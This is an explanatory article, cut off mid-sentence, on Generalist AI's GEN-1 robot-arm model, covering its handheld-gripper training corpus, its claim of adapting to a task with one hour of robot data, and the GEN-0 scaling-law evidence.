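# GEN-1's training data and its one-hour adaptation to new robot tasks

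## How robots learn tasks, and where GEN-1 comes from

GEN-1 is an AI model that controls robot arms. The American company Generalist AI released it in early April 2026, after training it from scratch on more than half a million hours of recordings of people handling objects. The company reports that about one hour of robot data was enough to adapt the model to each task it demonstrated, including folding boxes and packing phones. It says earlier general-purpose robot models that succeeded more than 90% of the time relied on enormous collections of recordings made on robots, which are expensive to produce.

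### From programs to policies

Factories have used robots since the early 1960s. These robots repeat a motion precisely, and they work well because engineers control their surroundings so that each part arrives in the same place and at the same angle. A programmer writes out the motion for one task, and the program usually has to change when the task does. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) gives the example of a machine that packs merchandise into boxes and may need an update when its operator switches to larger ones. Such programming takes specialist knowledge and, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, months of effort.

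A robot that learns instead runs a policy, a trained model that turns what the robot senses (camera images, the positions of its joints, sometimes force or touch) into its next movements, many times a second. The policy's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules for phones or boxes. Training sets those weights from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, with the sensor readings and the movement at each moment.

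In the most common form of training, the model receives the readings from one moment of a recording and predicts the next movement. The training software measures the difference between the predicted movement and the one the person actually made, which is called the prediction error. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Each such change is called a gradient step. Generalist AI notes that fitting earlier robot models to a new task could take tens of thousands of gradient steps.

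The same post traces teaching robots by showing to the 1954 patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot that could repeat a motion after a worker guided it through, and to Copy Demo, a 1970 MIT system that used a camera to view a structure of blocks and then built a copy. It is harder to train a policy that still works when the phone lies at an angle that appears in none of the recordings, and doing so takes a lot of varied data.

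### Why robot data is scarce

People had already written billions of pages for their own reasons before language models existed, and text alone is enough to train a model to predict the next word. The equivalent for robots would be a vast store of recordings that pair sensor readings with movements, but nobody had a reason to make one. Online video lacks much of this information. A clip of someone opening a jar shows the hands, but not how hard they grip or the exact path of the fingers, and it contains no commands that a robot arm could carry out. Robot data therefore has to be collected deliberately, and the collections are small compared with the web. DROID, which NVIDIA lists as a large real-world dataset, has more than 50,000 demonstrations.

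Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records. Each hour of data takes an hour of operator time and an hour of robot time, plus time to put the objects back. The movements also tend to be slow and halting, which Generalist AI attributes to a lack of force feedback (operators cannot feel what the gripper touches), delays in the system and a poor view of the work. The company has an interest in the comparison because it sells an alternative, but these reasons are plausible. A policy that imitates slow demonstrations will also be slow unless later training speeds it up.

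Teleoperated data is also specific to one embodiment, the body that a policy controls, including its arms, joints, cameras and hands. A recording from one robot may be of limited use on another whose arms bend differently.

One way around the shortage of physical data is to use data from the web. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from web images and text, in the hope that its knowledge of what a phone or a case is will help the robot handle them. A world model predicts how a scene will change, for example as video, and a robot can use these predictions to choose its movements. Generalist's founders helped invent VLAs, but *Going Beyond World Models & VLAs* (Generalist AI, 2026) describes training on images and text as a "crutch" for a field that did not have enough physical data of its own. The company calls GEN-1 neither a VLA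 nor a world model, and trained about 99% of the model's parameters (roughly, its weights) from scratch.

Generalist got around the shortage by recording people directly. Its collectors use handheld grippers, which are pincers that a person holds or wears, fitted with a camera and sensors to record both the view and the movement. No robot has to be present, and people can work at close to their normal speed. The drawback is that the data shows human arms moving the grippers. GEN-1's pretraining data contained no robot data, so the model has to adapt to a robot's body later.

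### One task from demonstration to robot

Suppose a workshop wants a two-armed robot to take a phone from a tray and press it into a plastic case. Generalist has tested GEN-1 on a similar task. An operator steers the robot through the job. The left gripper holds the case still while the right one lowers the phone at a slant, slides one edge under the lip and pushes the other edge down until it clicks. The computer stores the camera images, arm positions and movements throughout. If each attempt takes twenty seconds and resetting the parts takes ten, an hour yields 120 demonstrations.

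For a model that starts from random weights, 120 examples are little to learn from. It would have to learn what an edge looks like, how a held object tilts when it meets resistance and how two hands share a job, as well as the particular sequence for the phone. Developers therefore pretrain the model first, which means training it for a long time on varied recordings before anyone has chosen the phone task. The model might learn to predict movements from recordings of people peeling vegetables, threading bolts and folding clothes. Like the phone task, these all involve contact, grip and objects that shift.

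Post-training then fits the pretrained model to the task. In its commonest form, fine-tuning, the developer continues the same prediction exercise on the 120 phone demonstrations. Post-training can also include reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Generalist AI lists learning from experience among the ingredients of GEN-1, together with human guidance and changes to the way the finished model runs. The one-hour figure concerns this stage of the process. A pretrained model that could pack the phone with no training on that task would be working zero-shot. (Usage varies: in "zero-shot sim-to-real transfer" the policy has normally practised the task, but only in a simulator.)

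Finally, the robot works alone. The policy receives live camera images, outputs a short stretch of movement, then repeats this with new images that show the result. If the phone slips a centimetre in the gripper, the next images show the slip and the next movement can allow for it, which a replayed recording could not do. In training, every prediction starts from a recorded moment, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. On the robot, small errors add up and may leave the phone in a position that no demonstration covers, where the policy's predictions are least reliable. A model with a low prediction error can therefore still fail at the task, which matters when judging the evidence.

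### Generalist and its models

Veterans of Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics founded Generalist in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). The company is based in San Mateo, California (The Robot Report). Pete Florence, the chief executive, was a senior scientist at DeepMind who helped create PaLM-E, an early language model that also took in images and robot sensor readings, and RT-2, one of the first VLAs (SiliconANGLE, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*, 2026). Andrew Barry, the chief technology officer, came from Boston Dynamics. Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI (凤凰网, *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投*, 2026).

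Generalist AI's first large model, GEN-0, appeared in November 2025. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a scaling law for it, a formula that predicts how far error falls as pretraining data grows. GEN-1 followed five months later with more data, more computing power and new training methods. The company says GEN-0 did not perform well enough for commercial use, and that GEN-1 was its first model to do so on some tasks.

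Soon afterwards, on 4 June 2026, Generalist announced a $400 million round led by Radical Ventures, which brought its total funding to more than half a billion dollars, according to Generalist AI's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*. The round valued the company at $2 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). In late August the news site Axios reported a further investment of about $200 million, led by the venture firm 8VC. Generalist did not comment, but its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which 凤凰网 reproduces, shows an offering of about $208 million, of which investors had bought about $198 million. 中财网's *AI机器人黑马Generalist估值飙至30亿 通用模型或引爆行业ChatGP* (2026), a Chinese financial report that relies on unnamed sources, puts the new valuation at $3 billion and treats the money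 as an extension of the June round.

About a week before that news, Generalist AI had released GEN-1.5, which can attempt simple, short tasks after a single demonstration lasting seconds, though its success rates are modest. In mid-November 2026, GEN-1.5 was still the newest model on the company's home page, which offered access through a waitlist and named no customers. 中财网 mentions work with several customers but doesn't name them either. Almost every figure about GEN-1 therefore comes from Generalist's own tests.

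### What the one-hour claim says

In the opening summary of its GEN-1 announcement, Generalist AI writes that the model "requires only 1 hour of robot data for each of these results". It later writes that "these results require only approximately 1 hr of robot data". In both sentences, "these results" means the success rates and speeds that the company reports for particular tasks. The company shows six tasks in long runs and acknowledges in the limitations section that other tasks it tried did not reach the same success rates. The one-hour claim therefore covers completed work that Generalist selected, not new tasks that a customer might bring.

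Some press coverage omitted this restriction. Robotics and Automation News (2026) described GEN-1 as "requiring roughly one hour of robot-specific data to adapt to new tasks", which reads as a general property of the model. The Robot Report kept the restriction and attributed the claim to the company.

The words "robot data" narrow the claim further. They cover only recordings made on the robot itself, so the hour excludes the half-million hours of pretraining and would also exclude any recordings of the target task that people made with handheld grippers. But the claim is also stronger than it first appears, because pretraining included no robot data and the model must therefore learn both the robot's body and the task from that hour. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its VLA Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.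 Adaptation within hours is therefore not unique to Generalist, though DeepMind designed its model for many embodiments from the start, while GEN-1 was pretrained without robot data.

Generalist AI also claims that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. This relative claim could be true even if the one-hour figure held for only a few tasks. The company treats both as progress toward reducing the amount of robot data a task needs, which it calls X. It aims to keep lowering X while performance rises, and in the long term to perform whole categories of tasks zero-shot. Its intermediate milestone is to achieve success rates above 99% "broadly" with about an hour of robot data, which results on six tasks cannot establish.

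Some of the available evidence tests these claims more directly than the rest. GEN-0's prediction-error curves cover many tasks and amounts of data, but they measure predictions, and only some of the company's experiments extended the comparison to working robots. Trials that compare models with and without pretraining on the same task are more direct because they can show what pretraining adds. Generalist's account of how quickly it got a live demonstration running concerns elapsed time more than hours of data. The long unattended runs test whether the adapted policy is reliable, but they cannot show how little data it needed. GEN-1.5 extends the company's case to minutes and seconds of data, on easier tasks. The only evidence from outside Generalist comes from studies that pretrained on recordings of people, and they test the general method on other models and datasets.

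## What Generalist has disclosed about the data and the model

Generalist has described GEN-1 in blog posts and interviews but has not published a technical paper that would let another group rebuild the model. The basic method of recording work with a handheld gripper is much better documented. Researchers at Stanford University, Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute published a complete version of the method in 2024, with open hardware designs and software.

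### How a handheld gripper records a task

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu et al., 2024) describes a handheld, 3D-printed gripper, known as UMI, with two soft fingers and a trigger that opens and closes them. It weighs 780 grams, and its only sensing and recording unit is a GoPro camera fixed at the wrist. For two-handed work, a person holds one gripper in each hand. In one task, a person uses the gripper to place an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle turned to the left, and the video of that movement must then be converted into a form a robot can imitate.

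The images show roughly what the robot will see later, but the camera is so close to the fingers that the cup can hide much of the table. UMI therefore uses a fisheye lens with a 155-degree field of view. Two small mirrors at the edges of the picture show the object from other angles, which helps the policy judge depth.

The gripper's movement is harder to recover because the training software must infer the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at every moment from how the surroundings shift between frames. Images alone leave the scale uncertain, since a short movement close to a small object can look the same as a long movement far from a large one. The GoPro's built-in motion sensor measures acceleration and rotation, which resolves the scale and keeps the tracking going briefly when the picture blurs. The team measured average errors of 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees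 in orientation against a motion-capture system.

The software also needs the distance between the fingers, which it measures from printed markers in the camera's view. Because the fingers are soft, they move closer together when a person squeezes the cup harder, so the distance also gives some information about force.

Each demonstration pairs the gripper's camera images and recent poses with the poses that followed. UMI expresses every future pose relative to the current one. If the gripper moves directly away from a kitchen wall, from a distance of 400 millimetres to 420, the training target is a 20-millimetre movement in that direction, expressed in the gripper's own frame of reference. That target is equally meaningful for a robot on a table in another building. If T(t) is the gripper's pose at time t and t₀ is the moment of prediction, the target is T(t₀)⁻¹T(t).

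To run the trained policy, the researchers put the same fingers on a robot arm, with the same camera in the same place, so the robot's images look almost identical to those from the handheld device. The policy outputs poses for the gripper, and the arm's controller works out the joint angles that reach them, which lets one policy drive different arms. The cup policy succeeded in all 20 trials on one robot and in 18 of 20 on another. Both failures came from joints reaching their limits. If the developers know in advance which arm they will use, they can filter out demonstrations that the arm could not physically follow.

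Timing still differs between the person and the robot. The handheld recordings line up image and movement exactly, whereas a robot's camera, computer and motors all add delays. The UMI team measured these delays, discarded predicted movements whose moment had already passed, and sent the remaining commands early. Chi and colleagues tested several of these choices by removing them one at a time:

| Design choice | Task | Success with it | Success without it |
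|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheye view | Placing a cup | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20, with a 69-degree view |
| Movements relative to the current pose | Placing a cup | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20, with fixed room coordinates |
| Correction for delays | Tossing objects into bins | 105 of 120 | 69 of 120 |
| Position of each gripper relative to the other | Folding a sweater | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Most of these rows are based on 20 trials, and the team thinks imprecise calibration explains much of the poor result with fixed coordinates. The gaps are still large enough to show that how much a robot can learn from an hour of handheld recording depends on the camera, the tracking and the way the software represents movement.

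UMI also differs from GEN-1 in that Chi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, usually on 250 to 300 demonstrations, and used no robot data. Handheld recordings of a task can therefore be enough by themselves when the grippers match. Three people also recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 12 person-hours across 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor sites. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials at two locations that were not in its training data. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings failed every trial there, even though it started from the same pretrained image model. This result supports Generalist's decision to record in many places, although it concerns one task and a dataset thousands of times smaller than GEN-1's.

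### What is known about Generalist's devices

Andrew Barry, Generalist's chief technology officer, calls the company's recordings "UMI-style data" in a podcast interview, Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026). He describes the recording devices as gloves that people wear. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news article about the release, calls the devices "data hands".

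Generalist builds both the collection device and the robot's gripper so that the two resemble each other, as in UMI. Barry says the company could not find a gripper for sale that matched the data it wanted. The gripper has one degree of freedom, so it can only open and close, according to Samantha Castellanos, Generalist's founding mechanical engineer, in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026).

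How much Generalist took from UMI is less certain. Mitchell, a venture investor, writes that the UMI paper quickly became the foundation for the company. Barry says the founders knew about this way of collecting data before the paper, from about 2018, when Pete Florence made a video of it in a university laboratory. They did not then know what to do with so much data, he says. None of Generalist's three founders co-wrote the UMI paper. The two projects probably grew out of the same line of research, but their similarity does not show that Generalist uses UMI's cameras or software.

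Generalist writes in its essay *physical commonsense* that the devices are light and balanced, and that people can feel the forces on them. It says that after a few minutes wearers stop planning each finger movement and begin to react, and that people have used the devices to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. These examples suggest that the devices get in the way less than a remote-controlled robot would, although Generalist has published no measurements of speed or precision. In the UMI team's tests with its own device, users placed cups more than three times as fast as with teleoperation through a desktop controller, but at only 48% of the speed of a bare hand.

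The device may not record the force that its user feels. Generalist has not said whether its grippers measure contact force or touch, how many cameras they carry, or how the company tracks their position. Any of these could vary, since other groups have changed the UMI design in many ways. *RUMI* (2026), which adds augmented reality and haptic feedback (forces or vibrations that the user can feel), cites versions with force sensors, touch-sensitive fingers and three-dimensional vision. Measuring force or touch would matter for a task such as pressing a phone into its case, where the edge clicking into place may be easier to feel than to see.

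### What the corpus contains

In November 2025, Generalist AI reported that GEN-0's training data totaled 270,000 hours, recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world. By the release of GEN-1 in April 2026, the total had passed 500,000 hours. The company says the recordings cover millions of activities, in settings that include bakeries, laundromats and factories. The recordings have text labels, so staff can search for an activity by name.

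These totals fit the collection rate that Generalist reported. The corpus grew by 230,000 hours in the little over 21 weeks between the two announcements, or about 10,800 hours a week. In November the company had reported collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week and said the rate was rising. The growth is plausible because Generalist reports having thousands of devices, and even 2,000 would each have needed to record for only about five and a half hours a week. Nobody outside the company has audited the total.

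Later announcements do not show whether the growth continued. In July 2026, Generalist AI still gave the size of the corpus as more than 500,000 hours, although another 15 weeks at the earlier rate would have taken it past 650,000. In August, the company said it had searched 1,891,392 labelled scenes for activities similar to a test task. If those scenes made up 500,000 hours, each would average about 16 minutes, but the company did not define a scene or say whether the search covered the whole corpus.

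Generalist also sorts the recordings from its outside partners into classes, ranging from people repeating a specified task to people doing whatever they like. It has compared how well models learn from different mixtures of these classes. Recordings of ordinary work include mistakes, and Barry says the company has accidentally trained robots to miss an object before picking it up, because the people in the demonstrations had often missed and tried again.

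The range of tools also grew. In *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* (2026), Generalist reported about 9,000 variations of end effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm. Examples include five-fingered hands, power screwdrivers, tongs and whisks. The count also includes printed parts and small changes to the standard two-finger gripper, so there are fewer than 9,000 different kinds of tool. Generalist expects the standard gripper to matter more in practice than many of the others, much as English dominates the training of language models. The figure dates from three months after GEN-1's release, so it may not describe the data behind the April results. Adapting the model to some of the new tools required more recordings for each one.

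To move this much data, Generalist built special upload machines and had new internet lines laid to some collection sites. It used about 10,000 processor cores to prepare the recordings. In November 2025 it said its system could feed a model 6.85 years (about 60,000 hours) of experience per day of training. At that rate, one pass over 500,000 hours takes a little more than eight days. The rate doesn't show how long GEN-1 trained, because training may use some recordings many times and skip others. GEN-1.5, for comparison, had been pretraining for more than eight months when the company announced it.

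### Whether pretraining included robots

The company's two main posts describe the role of robots in its training data differently, which matters for the one-hour claim. The GEN-0 post says the data operation used thousands of "data collection devices and robots". Five months later, Generalist AI wrote that it had trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 "without any robot data".

Both statements can be true. Generalist also collects data for post-training, and the robots in the earlier post may have been used for that. They may also have been used to check the human recordings. Barry says the company built robots in its first year mainly to confirm that those recordings were good enough to transfer, to avoid collecting half a million hours of useless data. The later statement is more specific and names both models, so it deserves more weight, but the company has not explained the difference.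 If pretraining did include robot recordings, adapting the model with an hour of robot data would be less of an achievement, because the model would already have had some exposure to robot bodies.

### The people who make the recordings

Barry told Automated that Generalist first tried mailing devices to people, inviting them to its offices and working with partners that had access to large workforces. Some instructions were as loose as asking people to do their laundry. Many people were confused by the request until the company could show them videos of working robots. Partners in several countries now train their own collectors. Some collectors get extra pay for wearing the device at a job they already have, and others are paid only to wear it. Barry says the company tells collectors plainly that they are training robots, and that fewer people objected than he had expected. He gave no pay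 rates, and the account is the company's own.

Reports on other developers describe similar work but are not evidence about Generalist. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports on factory workers in India whose employers ask them to wear GoPro cameras. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) covers Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to film physical tasks from their own point of view. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (TMTPost, 2026) describes collectors in China who earn 120 yuan a day. Some steer robots through a headset, while others use UMI-type grippers or wear cameras.

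### The model

Generalist calls GEN-1 a large multimodal model, meaning it handles several kinds of input, and says it produces movements in real time. The company has given more detail about GEN-1.5, which takes in language, video with 30 seconds of memory, other sensor readings and the robot's sense of its own position, and outputs movements at 100 steps per second. Generalist has not published the same figures for GEN-1, and GEN-1.5's design may differ because the company changed the architecture during its training.

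The best-known feature of the design is Harmonic Reasoning, which Generalist introduced with GEN-0. It addresses the problem that a robot's surroundings can change while its model is computing, which language models do not face. A phone slipping out of a gripper, for example, keeps slipping. Many robot policies look at the scene, compute a series of movements and then carry them out, so part of each plan is already out of date when the robot starts to move.

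Generalist says it trains its models to think and act at the same time. According to a 2025 summary in the newsletter Data Points, the models process sensing and action tokens (small units of data) in asynchronous streams, so neither stream has to wait for the other. New camera images could then influence a movement already under way. The company has not explained what the "thinking" consists of or how it trains the two streams together, so outsiders cannot judge how much the method contributes.

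Generalist gave a rough outline of the architecture in a later analysis of how the model's weights changed during adaptation to new tools. The analysis divides the weights into sensor processing, harmonic reasoning and actuation, the part that produces movement.

GEN-1 extends this base with more pretraining, and Generalist says it found ways to learn more from the same amount of computing. For individual tasks, it then used reinforcement learning and what it calls multimodal human guidance, a term it does not define. Its engineers also wrote a new form of paged attention, a method of managing memory, so that a large model could run fast enough to control a robot.

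For this reason, the company says GEN-1 is better described as a system than as a model. Much of GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0 may come from the extra pretraining data, the reinforcement learning, or the software around the model. Generalist has not published tests that separate their effects.

### Why Generalist did not start from a VLA

Generalist trained roughly 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, meaning they started from random values. (In its robot trials, the company also uses "from scratch" for a model with no pretraining at all.) Barry's main reason for training this way is that a model of a given size can absorb only so much. He argues that, for a robot that works with its hands, knowledge from Wikipedia takes up room that would be better used for experience of friction and moving objects.

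The essay on physical commonsense also points out that web data contains no record of someone adjusting their grip as a jug gets lighter. A robot needs to link sensing and acting in this way, and Generalist believes a model learns to do so only from data that preserves the link.

A VLA developer inherits an architecture that other people designed for images and text. Generalist says complete control of its model lets it work faster, because it can redesign any part for real-time movement. It also says its own corpus has removed the shortage of physical data that made web pretraining useful.

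These arguments depend on having a very large dataset. Generalist makes the stronger claim that with enough data and compute "training from scratch always wins", but it has not published a comparison between GEN-1 and an equally large model that starts from a VLA. Its own experience also shows that borrowed parameters help when data is scarcer. Barry says the company once tried removing the last 1% and performance fell. It has not repeated the experiment since the corpus grew, though he suspects the model could now do without them.

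Even 1% of the parameters could be an important component. Generalist had scaled GEN-0 beyond 10 billion parameters by November 2025, and 1% of 10 billion is 100 million, about the size of a standard image-recognition network. Chi and colleagues tested a network of this kind, already trained on web images and captions, on a dish-washing task, and the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. With a different network that had no such training, it failed all 10 trials. Generalist has not said that its 1% processes images, so this is only one possibility, but it shows why the share of parameters is a poor measure of how much a model benefits from web data.

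A VLA's training on text also helps it follow spoken or written instructions and recognise objects by name, an advantage that Generalist's case mostly leaves out. Barry says language can be added later to a base model that can already handle physical contact, and that the company has done a little of this. The tasks GEN-1 has mastered are short and fixed, so they provide little evidence of whether adding language later works as well for a robot that must follow varied instructions.

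### What remains undisclosed

Besides the details of the handheld sensors, Generalist has left out most of what another laboratory would need to reproduce GEN-1 or to check the source of its data efficiency:

- GEN-1's number of parameters. The figure of more than 10 billion applies to GEN-0, and the newer model could be larger or smaller.
- The computing power used for pretraining and for each task. A small amount of robot data could still require a great deal of computation, and a customer would pay for both.
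- The training recipe, including the exact objective, the mixture of recordings and the number of times the model saw them. GEN-1.5 trained on randomly chosen continuous stretches of activity, but the company has not said whether GEN-1 did.
- The purpose and origin of the 1% of parameters that it did not train from scratch.
- How it counts an hour. A person wearing two grippers for an hour might contribute one hour or two, and the total might include time in which nothing much happens.
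- How much of the corpus resembles the demonstrated tasks. For its GEN-0 experiments the company used different people and places for pretraining and task data, but that does not exclude the same activity. If thousands of hours show people folding boxes, a robot that learns to fold one in an hour has had more relevant preparation than the hour suggests.
- How the reinforcement learning and human guidance worked on each task, and how much robot time they took.

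## How GEN-0's prediction error falls with more pretraining data

Generalist's most detailed evidence about pretraining comes from the experiments it published with GEN-0, which varied model size and the amount and kind of pretraining data. Most of these experiments measured prediction error on recordings held out of training. This requires no robot, so Generalist could compare many models across many tasks. The GEN-1 announcement does not include newer versions of these measurements.

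### Small models stopped improving

Generalist AI pretrained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and tracked their error on one long task that it had kept out of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter models levelled off early. The 6-billion-parameter model kept improving with more pretraining, and the 7-billion one did better still. Generalist calls the difference a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill requires a model above some minimum size. However, it reports no sizes between 1 and 6 billion, so the change could be either sudden or gradual.

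The company calls the levelling-off "ossification". *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) used this word for a stronger effect in language models. When task data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained from random weights, as if pretraining had made the weights too rigid to change. Generalist's small models stopped benefiting from pretraining, but the company did not show that pretraining harmed them.

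*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a similar comparison using recordings from handheld grippers. Xiaomi trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of recordings. Larger models predicted more accurately, but changing the amount of data made a bigger difference, and Xiaomi concluded that data was probably the main bottleneck. Its smallest model was more than twice the size of the Generalist models that stalled, and it used less than a tenth as much data. Both companies' results would make sense if training on more data requires a larger model.

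### More data, lower error

In the second experiment, Generalist pretrained models on different-sized subsets of its corpus. It then post-trained each model on 16 sets of tasks, including Lego building and fast-food packing. Models with more pretraining data had lower error on all 16 sets. The 16 results are not independent, because each model learned all the tasks together.

This experiment bears more directly on the one-hour claim than the comparison of model sizes, because it measures how much of the benefit of more pretraining data remains after post-training. More pretraining does not always improve the post-trained model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model saved at different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion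 tokens scored 2 to 3% lower on several tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning destroyed more of what the model had learned. The researchers saw no such drop in a 7-billion-parameter model, and Generalist reports none for GEN-0.

Generalist AI summarises its results with a scaling law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error on a set of tasks after post-training. D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement) rather than hours. The exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows. The constant D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1. The law applies when the task data and the amount of fine-tuning stay the same.

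The form comes from research on language models. Hernandez and colleagues quote an earlier version that also includes N, the number of parameters:

L = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α) + D_c / D]^α

N_c and α_N are also fitted constants. The first term almost disappears when the model is very large, which leaves GEN-0's formula. It stays significant in a small model, so the error levels off no matter how much data the developer adds. An ordinary limit on capacity could therefore explain why the 1-billion-parameter models stalled, without assuming a special threshold for physical skill.

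To see what the law predicts, compare the errors at two amounts of data, D₁ and D₂. The constant D_c cancels:

L(D₂) / L(D₁) = (D₁ / D₂)^α

Generalist's text does not give the fitted value of α, so the following example assumes 0.2 purely for illustration. Halving the error would then take 2^(1/0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. Growing the corpus from 270,000 to 500,000 hours, as Generalist did between GEN-0 and GEN-1, would multiply the error by (270/500)^0.2, or about 0.88. That is a cut of about 12%, provided the number of trajectories grew in proportion to the hours. The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

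| Assumed α | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error from 270,000 to 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 6% |
| 0.2 | 32 times as much | 12% |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 22% |

With an exponent of 0.2, each halving of GEN-0's error through data alone would require 32 times as much data. The first halving would require about 8.6 million hours of recordings in total. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in November 2025, collecting the additional hours would take about 16 years.

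The missing values cannot be taken from other research. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found power laws of the same type in imitation learning, but their constants depended heavily on the task, the model's architecture and how the data was divided into tokens.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, reported that the performance of robot models improves as a power law with data, model size and computing power. GEN-0 extended the evidence to a far larger collection of real manipulation recordings. Generalist AI's later claim that GEN-0 had shown "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics" is therefore overstated.

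### How far the curve extends

Generalist uses the law to predict results for datasets it does not yet have. For example, it says it can predict the error of a model pretrained on 1 billion trajectories on Clothes Handling, a set of tasks that includes sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace.

Under the formula, error approaches zero as data grows. Real prediction error has a floor above zero, because two people looking at the same tray may reach for the phone in different ways, and more data cannot show which way a particular person will choose. If more than half of GEN-0's remaining error were of this kind, even unlimited data could not halve the total. Curves with and without a floor can look almost the same over a limited range of data and differ noticeably only beyond it.

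The exponent may also change. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested how well several formulas predicted the error of robot world models, using training runs left out of the fit. A standard power law with a floor had prediction errors roughly two to three times as large as those of a formula whose exponent changed gradually. The study varied computing power rather than data, so it doesn't provide a correction for GEN-0, but it shows that a constant exponent can predict poorly beyond the fitted range.

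Generalist AI's later results suggest that prediction error is not close to any floor. In August 2026, the company reported that GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining, and that it could not yet see where the error would level off. Generalist had changed the architecture and training methods during those months, so this result does not test GEN-0's formula, which describes the effect of data alone.

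### Trading pretraining data for task data

The one-hour claim depends on how much task data pretraining can replace. Hernandez and colleagues measured this in language models by training some on Python code from random weights and pretraining others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same error. They called this extra amount the effective data transferred.

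In their example, a model with 40 million parameters had pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount. Across their experiments, it followed another power law:

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Because the exponent on D_F, 0.18, is far below 1, ten times as much fine-tuning data raises D_T by a factor of only about 1.5, so the benefit per character of Python falls by about 85%. Pretraining helps most when task data is scarcest, which is encouraging for a method that uses an hour of robot data. The law fitted well only when task data was scarce, and it became inaccurate as the amount approached what a model could use.

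Generalist AI says its own scaling laws can answer how much task data a developer can "buy" with more pretraining data. GEN-0's formula cannot do so alone, because it has no term for task data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested a formula that includes both:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and A, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that no amount of training can remove. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the first factor that would remain after unlimited pretraining because the pretraining data differs from the task. GEN-0's formula doesn't include G or E.

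Barnett fitted the formula to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which he fine-tuned on five small datasets. The transfer gap ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia, so the limit on what pretraining could contribute varied greatly with the task. The exponent for fine-tuning data, β, was low, between about 0.06 and 0.23, which makes pretraining more valuable than a small fall in error suggests. If β is 0.126, the value for a statistics textbook, a 12% fall in the factor in brackets lowers error as much as using about 2.7 times as much fine-tuning data, and a 25% fall lowers it as much as using ten times as much.

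These exponents come from four text datasets and a cat's genome, and robot policies may behave differently. Still, they show that GEN-1 could match GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, as Generalist reports it did in some tests, without a large fall in prediction error.

*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 method outside language, to models of heart signals, and found that pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks. As the amount of fine-tuning data increased, the benefit grew much more slowly for a dataset on structural heart disease, which was less similar to the pretraining data. The similarity between GEN-1's pretraining data and its demonstrated tasks could matter in the same way, but Generalist has not disclosed how similar they are.

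### Comparing mixtures of data

Generalist also tested whether the kind of recording matters. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three outside partners, with recordings that ranged from specified tasks to free activity. It then fine-tuned the models on 10 sets of long tasks and scored each model in two ways.

The first score was the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements. It can favor a worse policy when several movements would work. Suppose half of all people press the left edge of a phone into its case first, and half start with the right. Call these movements −1 and +1. A policy that always predicts the midpoint, 0, has a squared error of 1. A policy that picks a side at random has an error of 0 when it matches the recording and 4 when it does not, for an average of 2. The midpoint policy scores better, although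 pushing both edges at once may jam the phone.

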